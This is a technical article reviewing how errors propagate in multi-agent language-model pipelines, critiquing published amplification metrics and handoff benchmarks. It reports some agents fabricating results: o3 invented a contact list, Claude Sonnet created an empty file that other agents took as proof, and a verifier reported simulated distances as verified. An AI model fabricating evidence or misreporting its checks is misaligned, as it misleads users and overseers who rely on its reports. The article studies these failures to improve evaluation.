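As in the arithmetic chain, the agents handled visible faults well. They responded to at least 85% of wrong tools, arguments and formats, and fixed every fault they responded to. MetaGPT's software removed duplicate and circular messages by rule, and its robustness score stayed above 93%. Invented facts did much more damage, but unlike the hidden arithmetic faults, they weren't always fatal. MetaGPT keeps its messages in a shared pool, so GPT-5 could compare a false statement with the original task.

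The last row of the table reverses the stronger model's usual advantage. Jia and colleagues instructed the judge to trust every answer and then corrupted the reasoning it reviewed. GPT-5 mostly obeyed and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often challenged them. The test measures obedience to a bad instruction more than ability to recognize a faulty artifact, so it doesn't show that the weaker model is the better checker in normal use.

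The paper's "occurrence rate" is meant to measure how often a system detects a fault and responds, much like recovery recall. But the rate is 100% for the faults that told agents to trust each other, even in systems where no task then succeeded. This may be because the paper's list of responses includes fully accepting incorrect information. Reading the rate as recovery recall would suggest that the agents caught all of these faults, when they had accepted many of them.

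### From planted faults to natural ones

An average over planted faults depends on how many of each type the experimenter chose. If type *k* makes up a share *w_k* of the faults and agents recover from a fraction *r_k* of them, the overall recovery rate is

Σ *w_k* *r_k*.

With the five arithmetic faults in equal numbers, Sonnet's recovery rate is (1.00 + 0.30)/5, or 26%. If 80% were tool faults and the rest were evenly divided among the other four types, the same model's rate would be 82%. Predicting recovery in a real pipeline from a benchmark requires results for each fault type and an estimate of how common each type is in that pipeline.

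Wang and colleagues examined failed runs and found that 42% of the main faults were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as a claimed lookup that never happened, and 11% were misread or dropped observations. Few of these faults resemble a tool reporting its own failure. They also differ from a corrupted number in an arithmetic chain, because in the largest group the agents had enough information to decide better. A receiver with the same information might catch such mistakes more often than Claude caught the hidden faults, but a sample of failed runs can't show how often.

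A high average detection rate can hide the faults that matter in practice. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), the benchmark's own grader detected 91% of 416 planted faults but missed all 38 in which an agent skipped a necessary laboratory check. Those 38 account for virtually all of its misses. A checker that inspects individual steps flagged nine of the 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but hadn't retrieved the laboratory result that would justify the decision. These natural errors were of the same kind as the planted ones the grader always missed. If every natural fault were of this kind, the grader's detection rate would be zero instead of 91%.

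Planted errors may also be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes of the same type, as Gong and colleagues' results on step-by-step reasoning suggested. Evaluators can check this by measuring the same receiver on both kinds of error and reporting the two rates separately.

Natural faults can also spread along routes that don't exist in a fixed chain. Reid and colleagues describe an incident from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a chat and files. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while planning an event with three other agents. When Claude Sonnet was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there wasn't one. Cascade radius would be hard to calculate here, because the error spread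 through a shared file that any agent could open at any time.

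## How error grows with depth and architecture

In *OrchestraBench*'s arithmetic chains, an error corrupted more stages in a longer chain because there were more stages to corrupt. A long pipeline also fails more often than a short one, even when no mistake makes another more likely. A claim that a system amplifies errors therefore means little unless it is compared with the failure rate expected from length alone.

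### Growth without any spread

If each step is right with probability 0.95, the compounding formula gives the chance of failure after *n* independent steps as

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each step has a 5% chance of error, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one error is 5% for one step, 22.6% for five and 40.1% for ten. Dividing by the one-step error gives factors of 4.5 and 8.0. Reporting the second as "eightfold amplification" would be misleading, because no error in this system affects any other.

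A fairer measure divides the observed failure rate by the independent prediction:

excess amplification = observed failure / (1 − *pⁿ*).

If the ten-step chain fails in 55% of runs and the formula predicts 40%, the excess is 0.55/0.40, or about 1.4. When the steps differ in reliability, the product of their success rates replaces *pⁿ*. The excess can fall below 1. For GPT-5.5's twenty-segment chains in *APIFlow-Bench*, it is 0.27/0.65, or 0.42, partly because the grading is easier.

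Excess amplification has a ceiling, because no chain can fail more than 100% of the time. In the ten-step example it can't exceed 1/0.40, or 2.5, and in very long chains the ceiling approaches 1. Comparing the logarithms of the success rates avoids this:

ln(observed success) / ln(predicted success).

For the same example, this is ln 0.45 / ln 0.599, or 1.56. The table shows both measures when each step succeeds 95% of the time in isolation but 92.3% inside the pipeline.

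| Steps | Predicted failure | Observed failure | Excess amplification | Ratio of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.6% | 32.9% | 1.46 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 55.0% | 1.37 | 1.56 |
| 20 | 64.2% | 79.8% | 1.24 | 1.56 |
| 40 | 87.1% | 95.9% | 1.10 | 1.56 |

The excess shrinks as the chain gets longer, even though each step is equally impaired in every row. A benchmark that compares chains of different lengths should therefore also report the ratio of logarithms.

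Neither number shows why the steps do worse. The cause could be inherited errors, longer prompts, or harder inputs than the ones used to measure *p*.

### The 17.2 and 4.4 figures

The most widely quoted error amplification figures are 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator. Both come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work separately and a final step combines their outputs. In a centralized team, a coordinator divides the work among three agents and reviews what they return. In a decentralized team, the agents debate for three rounds. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct contact between agents.

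The original experiments tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four benchmarks covering financial analysis, web research, office tasks and planning in Minecraft. Each team of agents had the same total budget of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as a single agent.

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, defined error amplification as a ratio of failure probabilities,

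*A* = *E*(team) / *E*(single agent),

and listed 17.2 and 4.4 as its values. They can't be values of this ratio. The single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average, so a team with 17.2 times that failure rate would fail more than 900% of its tasks. The highest possible value is 1/0.534, or 1.87.

A later version of the paper distinguishes two factors. The task-level factor uses the formula above and is about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level factor ranges from about 4 to 17, and both well-known figures are trace-level factors. Kim and colleagues estimate this factor by analysing the tokens in execution traces, which are the records of what the agents wrote and did. The paper doesn't seem to give a formula for calculating the factor from tokens, so it is unclear what counts as one error, and other researchers can't readily recompute the factor.

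The paper's other results give much smaller numbers for the same teams.

| Compared with a single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks, from the average success rates | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Factual error rate | 1.05 | about 0.77 |
| Trace-level factor | 17.2 | 4.4 |

The 0.77 is an average over the centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams, whose factual error rate was 22.7% lower than the single agent's. By that measure a coordinator reduces errors, but by the trace-level factor it more than quadruples them. The trace-level factor can't be a ratio of factual error rates. A 17.2-fold increase would require a single-agent rate below 6%, because no rate can exceed 100%, but the paper gives single-agent rates of 12% to 25% for each of three types of error.

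Independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents failed 53%, so the independent teams' score of 17.2 doesn't mean they fail 17 times as often. The score also doesn't measure how errors travel along a chain, because agents in an independent team never read one another's work and hand off only to the step that combines their outputs. A single agent scores 1.0 on this scale, so the 4.4 for centralized teams isn't a 4.4-fold reduction. It is well above a single agent's score, though below that of independent teams.

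The task-level factor is easier to interpret, but its average hides large differences between tasks. The reported success rates imply these values:

| Task | Single agent fails | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 65% | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Web research | 68% | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Office tasks | 37% | 1.19 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 43% | 1.92 | 1.66 | 1.55 |

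Every kind of team reduced failures in financial analysis, where agents can examine revenue and costs separately, but increased them in Minecraft, where each crafting step changes the inventory available for the next. An architecture's amplification factor therefore depends on the task.

Even a task-level factor well above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that agents passed errors to one another. The total budget was fixed, so each agent in a team had less room to reason than the single agent, and the team used some of the budget on messages. The factor combines the effects of these limits with the effect of faulty handoffs. Among three newer models on the web research tasks, GPT-5.2 failed more often as an independent team than alone (a factor of 1.18), while Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash failed slightly less often (0.94 and 0.97).

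The trace-level factor doesn't predict performance reliably. In the first version's regression, a higher factor was associated with a larger drop in performance on tasks with more tools (*p* = 0.007). The later version adds software repair and command-line tasks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. In that version the effect disappears (*p* = 0.33), and the factor's main effect isn't significant either. The regression also uses one fixed value of the factor per architecture for every task and model. With only five architectures, it can hardly separate error amplification from other differences between them, such as the number of messages or the token cost. Kim and colleagues now describe the differences in trace-level amplification as a directional pattern. Their best-supported finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well.

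Theory hasn't settled how architecture affects error growth. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, compares agent systems to gene networks and derives a theorem about error amplification from how agents are connected, but claims only qualitative agreement with published benchmarks. One of the paper's designs lets an action proceed only after two separate approvals, and its error bounds account for correlation between the two. For example, if each of two checkers accepts 20% of faulty artifacts, both accept 4% when their mistakes are independent and 20% when they miss the same faults. Requiring both approvals can also increase the share of sound artifacts that are challenged. If each checker challenges 5% of them, together they challenge up to 10%.

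### The last agent compared with the first

An experimenter can also look for amplification within a chain by scoring each agent's output and comparing the scores. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) did this in 500 runs on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Half the chains had two agents and half had three. Each agent after the first saw the original prompt and all the earlier answers before writing its own.

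The researchers split every answer into single factual claims and scored each claim between 0 (supported) and 1 (unsupported), using reference facts and a model as judge. An answer's hallucination score *h* is the average over its claims. The change at one step is

ρᵢ = (*hᵢ* − *hᵢ*₋₁) / *hᵢ*₋₁,

and the amplification factor for a chain of *L* agents is

*A_L* = *h_L* / *h*₁.

If the error score goes from 0.40 to 0.30 to 0.33, the two steps change it by −25% and +10%, and the factor is 0.83. This chain reduces error overall even though its last agent increases it.

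| | First agent's score | Last agent's score | Amplification factor | Factual accuracy, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.84 | 79.5% → 79.0% |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.64 | 78.9% → 76.9% |

Jamshidi and colleagues conclude that deeper chains suppress hallucination but reduce accuracy somewhat. The results can't establish that depth suppresses hallucination, because depth and model appear to change together. GPT-5.3's average score over the whole experiment, 0.418, exactly equals the average of the first agents' scores in the two kinds of chain, and Llama 3 70B's average, 0.272, exactly equals the third agents' score. Evidently GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third. If Llama simply makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3 on this scale, the factor of 0.64 could arise without any agent correcting another. Rotating the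 order of the models would test this.

The researchers also model the scores as a process in which each one depends on the last:

*hᵢ* = α*hᵢ*₋₁ + *c* + noise,

where *c* is the contribution of the prompt. If α is between 0 and 1, the expected score settles at *c*/(1 − α). With α = 0.6 and *c* = 0.1, for example, a chain that starts at 0.42 goes to 0.35 and then 0.31, and eventually settles at 0.25, with smaller changes at each step. In the three-agent chains, DeepSeek's overall average implies a middle score of about 0.352. The score therefore fell by 0.071 and then by 0.079, which gives α a value of about 1.1. Under this model such a decline would speed up and take the score below zero, which is impossible. A switch to a different model at each position is a simpler explanation.

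A baseline in which one model revises its own answer gives a cleaner comparison. Its hallucination score was 0.371, or 0.89 times the 0.418 for a single answer. Giving a model retrieved documents lowered the score further, to 0.333, and produced the highest factual accuracy of any method tested, 79.8%. The three-agent chain had a lower hallucination score but lost accuracy.

Whether error grows along a chain can depend on which error is measured. In the three-agent chains, factual inaccuracy rose from 21.1% to 23.1%, an amplification factor of 1.10, while hallucination fell in the same runs, with a factor of 0.64.

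Deleted claims are one reason the two can diverge. When Jamshidi and colleagues tracked individual claims from one agent to the next, 54.6% of the transitions corrected or weakened a hallucinated claim, 7.3% amplified one, and 15.2% removed or distorted a correct claim. Suppose an answer has ten claims, four of them false, and each false claim scores 1 and each true claim 0. Deleting two false claims lowers the average from 0.40 to 0.25 without correcting anything, while deleting two true claims instead raises it to 0.50 without adding an error. A score averaged over surviving claims should therefore be reported with the number of claims deleted.

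### Spread through a network

Agents that exchange messages repeatedly can pass an error back and forth, so the number of stages no longer describes the risk well. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this as spread through a network. An error grows if

βλ > δ,

where β is the rate at which an agent passes the error to another that reads it, δ is the rate at which an agent corrects it, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network. The eigenvalue summarizes how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads *k* others, λ is *k*. Epidemic models have a threshold of the same form, with infection and recovery in place of adoption and correction.

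In a simple version of such a model, an error's prevalence changes by a factor of roughly 1 + βλ − δ each round while the error is still rare. An invented example could use β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3.

| Connections among five agents | λ | βλ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone else | 4 | 0.4 | Grows by 10% a round |
| Four agents exchange messages only with a coordinator | 2 | 0.2 | Shrinks by 10% a round |
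| Each agent reads only the one before it | 0 | 0 | Dies out |
| No agent reads another | 0 | 0 | Dies out |

After ten rounds, an error that began in 1% of agents on average would be in about 2.6% with full connections and about 0.35% with the coordinator. The agents correct errors equally well in both cases, and only the connections differ.

The condition is a poor guide to one-way pipelines because it describes whether an error keeps circulating, which requires a loop. A one-way pipeline's largest eigenvalue is always zero, so by this condition an error counts as dying out at any positive correction rate, however readily agents adopt it. Yet a fault can corrupt every stage in a single pass, as the hidden faults did in *OrchestraBench*.

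The spread condition also ranks architectures differently from the trace-level factor. Independent teams are the safest by the spread condition because they have no connections for errors to spread through, but they have the worst trace-level factor. The rankings differ because the spread condition concerns errors passed between agents, while the trace-level factor includes errors that an agent makes alone and nobody corrects.

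A single β is also a strong simplification. In the planted-fault experiments, failed tool calls rarely spread, while plausible wrong numbers nearly always did. A realistic model would need a separate rate for each type of fault, and the same network could be above the threshold for one type and below it for another.

### Predicting the system from its parts

If an experimenter measures how each component responds to sound and faulty inputs, those local responses can predict the error of the whole system. REPA is a method of this kind. For a chain, a minimal version needs two numbers for each stage. Let *u* be the chance that its output is wrong after a sound input and *v* the chance that it is wrong after a faulty one. If a share *F* of inputs is faulty, the share of faulty outputs is

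*F′* = *Fv* + (1 − *F*)*u*.

This is the two-receiver formula, except that *u* now includes the receiver's new mistakes as well as the sound artifacts it breaks. As before, 1 − *v* is the repair rate.

Barrak's planner, executor and critic pipelines allow a small test. The executors repaired 26.8% of the wrong answers they received and spoiled 0.64% of the right ones. If the critics, who received 287 wrong answers and 1,817 right ones, had responded at the same rates, they would have left

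287 × 0.732 + 1,817 × 0.0064 ≈ 222

wrong answers. The actual number was 228. The prediction is close, although both roles used the same three models on the same questions, so this was an easy test.

The same formula shows what more stages might do. Critics repaired 27.2% of wrong answers and spoiled 1.05% of right ones. If further critics kept those rates, the error rate would fall from 10.8% towards

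0.0105 / (0.0105 + 0.272) ≈ 3.7%

and stay there, because each new stage would then spoil as many answers as it repaired. Real pipelines would probably level off at a higher rate, since the errors that survive several critics are likely to be the harder ones.

Local responses also isolate how much one error contributes to the next, which excess amplification cannot do. The difference *v* − *u* is the extra chance of a wrong output when the input is faulty. A difference of zero means the stage errs equally often whatever it receives, and a difference of one means a faulty input always produces a wrong output. In Barrak's pipelines, the difference is about 0.72 per stage. If that value holds at each stage, one fault raises the chance of a wrong output by 72 percentage points after one stage, 52 after two and 37 after three.

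Such a calculation fails when a stage's response depends on more than whether its input is faulty. In *OrchestraBench*, for example, Claude sometimes resolved the ambiguous instruction itself but hardly ever repaired a wrong guess at a later stage. A receiver that can still see the ambiguous instruction has a very different chance of repairing the error from one that sees only the resulting number. An experimenter therefore has to measure each stage's response with the information it will have in the pipeline.

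### Estimating loss from logs

Measuring local responses takes controlled runs, but a company already has logs of its pipeline's ordinary work. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) tried to estimate the loss per handoff from logs, but the estimate was biased. Such bias can arise easily, as the simplest version of the calculation shows.

If each handoff keeps a fraction *k* of runs on track, runs with *m* more handoffs should succeed *kᵐ* times as often. Success rates for short and long runs then give

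loss per handoff = 1 − (*S*(long) / *S*(short))^(1/*m*).

Suppose runs with two handoffs succeed 90% of the time and runs with six succeed 60% of the time. The estimated loss is 1 − (0.60/0.90)^(1/4), or 9.6% per handoff. But a planner may split hard tasks into more pieces than easy ones. If the easy tasks would have succeeded 90% of the time and the hard ones 60% of the time with any number of handoffs, then the handoffs caused none of that loss, and all of it comes from task difficulty.

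Logs can also understate the risk of handoffs. If a system records only runs that reach the end, its logs omit any run that a handoff stopped, and the long runs that remain make handoffs look safer than they are. Cause and effect can also be confused when a pipeline adds a checking stage because an early result looks doubtful, since the doubtful result led to the extra handoff rather than the reverse.

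More logs of the same kind wouldn't remove these biases. Measuring the loss per handoff requires running the same tasks with randomly assigned numbers of handoffs, while keeping the model, tools and total budget the same. Even then, splitting a task into more handoffs also gives each component a smaller job. A control in which one agent does the same small jobs in sequence, with its full context intact, would separate the effect of dividing the work from the loss in handing it off.

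### What "error amplification depth" could mean

The name Shi and colleagues gave this measure could refer to the cascade radius, to the depth at which a system's failure rate first exceeds the independent prediction by some margin, or to the distance over which a fault still affects the result.

In a one-way chain that produces one artifact per stage, a single fault can persist or fade but can't grow, because it can make at most one artifact wrong at each stage. A fault can grow only if the pipeline branches, so that several later components use the same faulty artifact. A benchmark for chains therefore measures persistence, even if its results are labeled amplification.

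The depth at which failure exceeds the prediction for independent steps is the least useful of these meanings. It depends on the chosen margin and on how well *p* represents the steps in use, and it can't show whether the extra failures come from inherited errors or from steps that have become harder.

An experimenter can measure how many stages a fault corrupts by planting the fault and subtracting the errors that also occur in clean runs. Let *D*(*j*) be the share of runs in which the *j*th stage after the fault is wrong, minus the same share in clean runs. Suppose the next three stages are wrong in 90%, 80% and 70% of runs with the fault, and in 10%, 15% and 20% of clean runs. The differences are 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50. Their sum, 1.95, is the average number of extra stages that the fault corrupted. Without the subtraction, the count would be 2.4. A benchmark should also report the separate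 differences, because adding stages increases the sum.

How far a fault carries can be measured, regardless of the chain's length, by the number of stages it takes for its effect to halve. In Barrak's pipelines, where 0.72 of the effect remained after each stage, that takes about two stages. In the arithmetic chains, the hidden faults never faded, so their effect never halved.

Both versions need an outside standard for judging the intermediate artifacts. This is easy for arithmetic but difficult for a research plan, where experts may disagree about whether an intermediate step is wrong. A benchmark that has an answer key only for the final result can instead plant comparable faults at different distances from the end and compare the final failure rates. If a fault one stage from the end raises the final failure rate by 50 percentage points, one two stages away by 36, and one three stages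 away by 26, each extra stage reduces the effect to about 72% of its previous size. The faults must be equally hard to detect at every position, or the results will reflect the choice of faults as well as the distance.

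## Telling an adopted error from a reported or repeated one

Even with an answer key for every stage, evaluators have to decide what each stage did with a fault. If a wrong city appears in an agent's output, the agent may have adopted the error, or it may be pointing out that a teammate made it. Evaluators often leave this decision to another language model. The false accept rate, repair rate and cascade radius all depend on this decision.

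### A travel plan with a wrong destination

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdrew a claim from its first version, a June 2026 preprint, that errors spread when agents read each other's full outputs. In the preprint, the hallucination rate rose from 0.492 without messages to 0.658 with them. Those runs saved only the judge's summaries, so nobody can re-score them. A later, unpublished version of the experiment showed a similar rise, from 0.289 to 0.554, and its outputs survive.

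In that version, three agents write a travel plan. A planner drafts the itinerary, a booking agent arranges flights and a hotel, and an advisor covers weather and restaurants. Rodrigues planted an error in each agent's background information. The booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination and airport, which it had to report in every update. The advisor had weather for the wrong month. The planner's notes covered only part of the trip, although its instructions included the correct length. The agents either exchanged no messages or worked under full broadcast, in which each received the others' outputs.

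GPT-4o-mini checked eight outputs from each trial against six facts, such as the destination and the budget. It flagged a fact if the output contained any statement incompatible with it, and the score was the share of facts flagged.

In October, Rodrigues had models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba re-score 1,832 saved outputs. For each fact, each judge chose one of four labels:

- asserted wrong, if the output states a wrong value as its own or plans on it
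- attributed, if a wrong value appears only as what another agent or record says, or as one side of an open conflict
- asserted correct
- absent.

The majority label counted. An output that names the right city in one place but plans for the wrong one in another is "asserted wrong". The original judge's question covers the first two labels together, so

mention rate = asserted rate + attributed rate.

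The table gives the results for agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 25 trials without messages and 10 with full broadcast.

| | No messages | Full broadcast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| New judges, mention rate | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| New judges, attributed rate | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| New judges, asserted rate | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

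When Rodrigues scored the new judges' labels for mentions, they reproduced most of the original increase, so the problem was the question, not a weak judge. The asserted rate didn't detectably change (95% interval −0.046 to +0.004). Of the 50 outputs the planner and the advisor wrote under full broadcast, the judges found that 49 attributed the wrong destination to someone else and one gave only the correct destination.

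The booking agent may even have improved. It asserted the wrong destination in 72 of 75 outputs without messages and in 24 of 30 with full broadcast. In the other six full-broadcast outputs, it reported the conflict. Reporting an error still counts as mentioning it, so a switch from asserting to reporting doesn't change the original score.

### Detection scored as spread

Suppose the user asks for a trip to Barcelona, but the booking agent writes to the planner and the advisor that the trip is to Lisbon. Three hypothetical teams respond differently.

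| | Outputs that mention Lisbon | Outputs that assert Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| Both teammates report the conflict and plan for Barcelona | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Both teammates switch to Lisbon | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Both teammates plan for Barcelona and don't mention the conflict | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Before the message went out, one output in three mentioned Lisbon. A judge that flags mentions therefore scores the first team as having tripled the error, with a cascade radius of 2 and a false accept rate of 100%, when the correct values are 0 and 0%. The same judge can't tell the first team from the second, and it ranks the third team best, although nobody on that team has warned the user about a flight to Lisbon.

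The size of this bias depends on how much of each other's work the agents read. Rodrigues also tested two arrangements in which agents exchanged summaries instead of full outputs. The attributed rate rose by 0.019 and 0.015, compared with 0.220 under full broadcast. Comparing architectures by scoring mentions will therefore make those with more communication look more prone to error.

### How firm the correction is

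No human has checked the new labels yet, although Rodrigues has set aside 120 outputs for this. The asserted rate rises when agents have planted errors, but 97% of the increase comes from the booking agent, whose instructions require it to state the wrong values. The increase therefore doesn't show that the judges would notice a planner adopting a teammate's error.

Some outputs are also hard to classify. One planner's summary contained the line "Destination: Lisbon, Portugal (per Booking Agent)", which the judges labelled as attributed. Counting this and five other doubtful outputs as errors would move the difference from −0.021 to +0.004, still close to zero.

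In November, Rodrigues ran 40 new trials of each arrangement with two Claude models as judges. Under full broadcast, the asserted rate fell by 0.051 if both judges had to agree on an error, and rose by 0.016 (0.002 to 0.030) if one judge was enough. Some adoption is possible, and in the earlier trials with Llama agents, 2 of 40 teammate outputs did assert the wrong destination. But even a rise of 0.016 is far below 0.265. The agents' prompts had asked them to flag discrepancies, which encourages reporting, but the mention rate still rose under full broadcast when Rodrigues removed those requests.

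The contrast was sharpest with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agents, in 16 trials of each arrangement. With the same model as judge, the mention rate rose from 0.345 to 0.573 while the asserted rate fell from 0.156 to 0.018. Scoring by mentions would have made errors appear two-thirds more common, even though the rate at which agents asserted them fell by almost 90%.

A scorer can also make the opposite mistake and count any expressed doubt as a rejection. In the override experiment, DeepSeek remarked that its teammate's choice was odd and then gave the same wrong answer. The score should depend on the value the output ends up using, which is easy to identify in a one-word answer but much harder in a travel plan.

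### Finished work that the receiver repeats

Labelling text doesn't show what an agent does next. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave six models work that GPT-5 had left unfinished. In 300 tasks, the receiving model had to find the code relevant to a reported software problem. In another 739, it continued a conversation, a customer's order or a progress report. It received either the end of the transcript or a structured note of the same length, in which GPT-4.1 listed the facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work.

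The code tasks mainly show how much information a message can leave out. On average, the notes included 93.0% of the relevant file paths that GPT-5 had already come across, while the transcript endings included 12.6%. All six receivers located the relevant lines better with the notes than with the transcript endings. A simple program that copied file paths out of the notes identified the right files about as well as the models (F1 of 0.578, against 0.531 to 0.599), so the file score largely reflects what the note contained. The models did much better than the program at finding the exact lines.

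The order tasks can isolate misuse, which occurs when the receiver has the information and acts against it. In 19 of them, both the structured notes and the transcripts stated that GPT-5 had already updated the delivery address, which gives 114 attempts per message type across six receivers. Receivers repeated the update in two attempts with structured notes and in none with transcripts. Both repeats came from the same task, where the only remaining step was to submit a final report. Qwen updated the address again and never submitted the report.

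Misuse of this kind is rare, at 1.8% with structured notes (95% interval about 0.5% to 6%). The difference between two cases and zero is too small to show that notes cause it.

Let ℓ be the share of messages that omit a completed action, *a* the chance that the receiver repeats the action when the message omits it, and *b* the chance when the message records it. The share of handoffs with a repeat is then

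ℓ*a* + (1 − ℓ)*b*.

If ℓ is 20%, *a* is 30% and *b* is 2%, the receiver repeats 7.6% of actions. Perfect messages would lower this to 2%, while a receiver that never ignored a record would lower it only to 6%. You can't tell from the total alone whether to improve the messages or the receiver.

One of the benchmark's criteria blurs this distinction because it counts GPT-5's update calls along with the receiver's. It allows at most one update call in the whole history, and receivers met it in 95.3% of attempts with notes. In 15 of the 386 order tasks, however, GPT-5 had already made more than one update call, so no receiver could meet the criterion. The published counts imply that these tasks account for 90 of the 108 failures.

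For GPT-5.4, Li and colleagues also measured how often it met every criterion on all 739 continuation tasks when it had more information.

| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|
| End of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured note | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state | 85.3% |

Restoring the lost history added 13 points. Stating the correct current state, so that the model didn't have to work it out from that history, added another 27. The model therefore lost more points here from difficulty using information than from missing it. The comparison between notes and transcripts depends on the criteria, though. When Li and colleagues added a check on the order's status, notes went from doing better than transcripts to doing worse for five of the six receivers, although only one of those five deficits was clearly distinguishable from zero.

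### The cost of rediscovery

A receiver can often reconstruct information missing from a message, but final accuracy doesn't show the effort this takes. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured this effort by interrupting a coding agent on 75 software tasks at three points: after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. Not every run reached all three points, which left 181 handoffs.

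At each handoff, a successor took over the same code and received the first agent's full log, a written summary, a structured note, or no explanation. The table gives the median number of events (the successor's actions and the results its tools returned) and the share of handoffs that ended with the task solved.

| Successor | Code only | Full log | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
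| Qwen, events | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Qwen, solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma, events | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Gemma, solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral, events | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |
| Devstral, solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

Gemma solved about as many tasks with a summary as without one, but it needed a third fewer events and 57% fewer prompt tokens. These figures exclude writing the summary. With the full log, the first prompt was about twelve times as long as with code alone, but total prompt tokens fell by at least half because the successor explored less.

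The solved rate also combines finishing incomplete work with leaving finished work alone. The code was already correct at 61 of the 181 handoffs. Devstral broke it in 14 of those cases when given no explanation, and in one when given a summary. Of the 17 extra tasks that Devstral solved with a summary, 13 came from not damaging finished work and three from completing unfinished work. In the remaining task, the first agent had broken something that used to work.

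Explanations can mislead too. In individual runs, KC and Budathoki found successors that trusted the first agent's interpretation too much and kept following an unproductive path instead of rechecking the code. Every prompt had told the successor to treat the explanation as historical notes and verify it. KC and Budathoki don't count these cases, but their paired runs give a rough idea of the scale. With each kind of explanation, the successor failed at 4 to 10 of the 181 handoffs that the same successor solved without it. Some of those failures will be due to over-trust, and others to missing details or chance.

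### Tracing a failure to its origin

An evaluator reading a finished log has to work backwards from the failure. Wang and colleagues had a model do this for the 95 failed runs described earlier. For each run, the model recorded the earliest fault whose effects reached the failure and each later point at which an agent reused the corrupted information, but no person checked these labels.

Runs had a median of five such hops between the origin and the visible symptom, with a range of two to eight. This isn't a median cascade radius, because an agent can reuse its own mistaken belief, which adds a hop without a handoff. It is also weak evidence about very long tasks, since 59 of the 95 runs come from a collection in which a typical run has about nine steps.

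It is also hard to decide which fault to blame. In 88 of the runs, people had already marked the decisive mistake. The model placed the error's origin at the same step in 40 of these runs, at an earlier step in 37 and at a later step in 11. When the origin was earlier, the plan or a list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the marked step acted on it. The agent at the marked step may therefore have accepted the fault rather than created it.

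A text search of 58 runs from one system found 26 in which a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators attributed 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator.

In 68 of the runs, evidence against the error was present before the failure. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on, as when a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Those 19 runs are the reverse of Rodrigues's travel agents, because the agents mentioned the truth and kept the error. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

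### What failed runs leave out

The sample excludes every run that a repair saved, so these numbers should not be read as a false accept rate of nearly 90%. The invented pipelines below, each with 1,000 runs and one faulty handoff per run, show how much this exclusion can matter.

| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver accepts the fault and the run fails | 270 | 810 |
| Receiver challenges it but the run still fails | 30 | 90 |
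| Receiver challenges it and the run succeeds | 700 | 100 |
| Accepted faults as a share of failed runs | 90% | 90% |
| False accept rate | 27% | 81% |

Someone who studied only the failures would conclude that the receivers are equally careless. Let *q* be the share of failed runs in which the receiver accepted the fault, and *s* the share of challenges that save the run. If every accepted fault leads to failure, then

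false accept rate = *q*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *qs*).

In 88% of Wang and colleagues' runs with contradicting evidence, no agent acted on that evidence. Counting these runs as acceptances gives *q* = 0.88. The false accept rate would then be 88% if challenges never save a run, 79% if half of them do, 42% if nine in ten do, and 7% if 99 in 100 do. Failed runs can't be used to estimate *s*, the share of challenges that save a run, because they contain no successful challenges. They also leave out accepted faults that turn out to be harmless, which biases the estimate downward.

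The selection also occurs within failed runs. In most of the 11 runs where the model placed the origin later than the human label did, the labelled step was a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different fault caused the failure. Wang and colleagues' main record includes only faults that led to the failure, so it leaves out these repairs.

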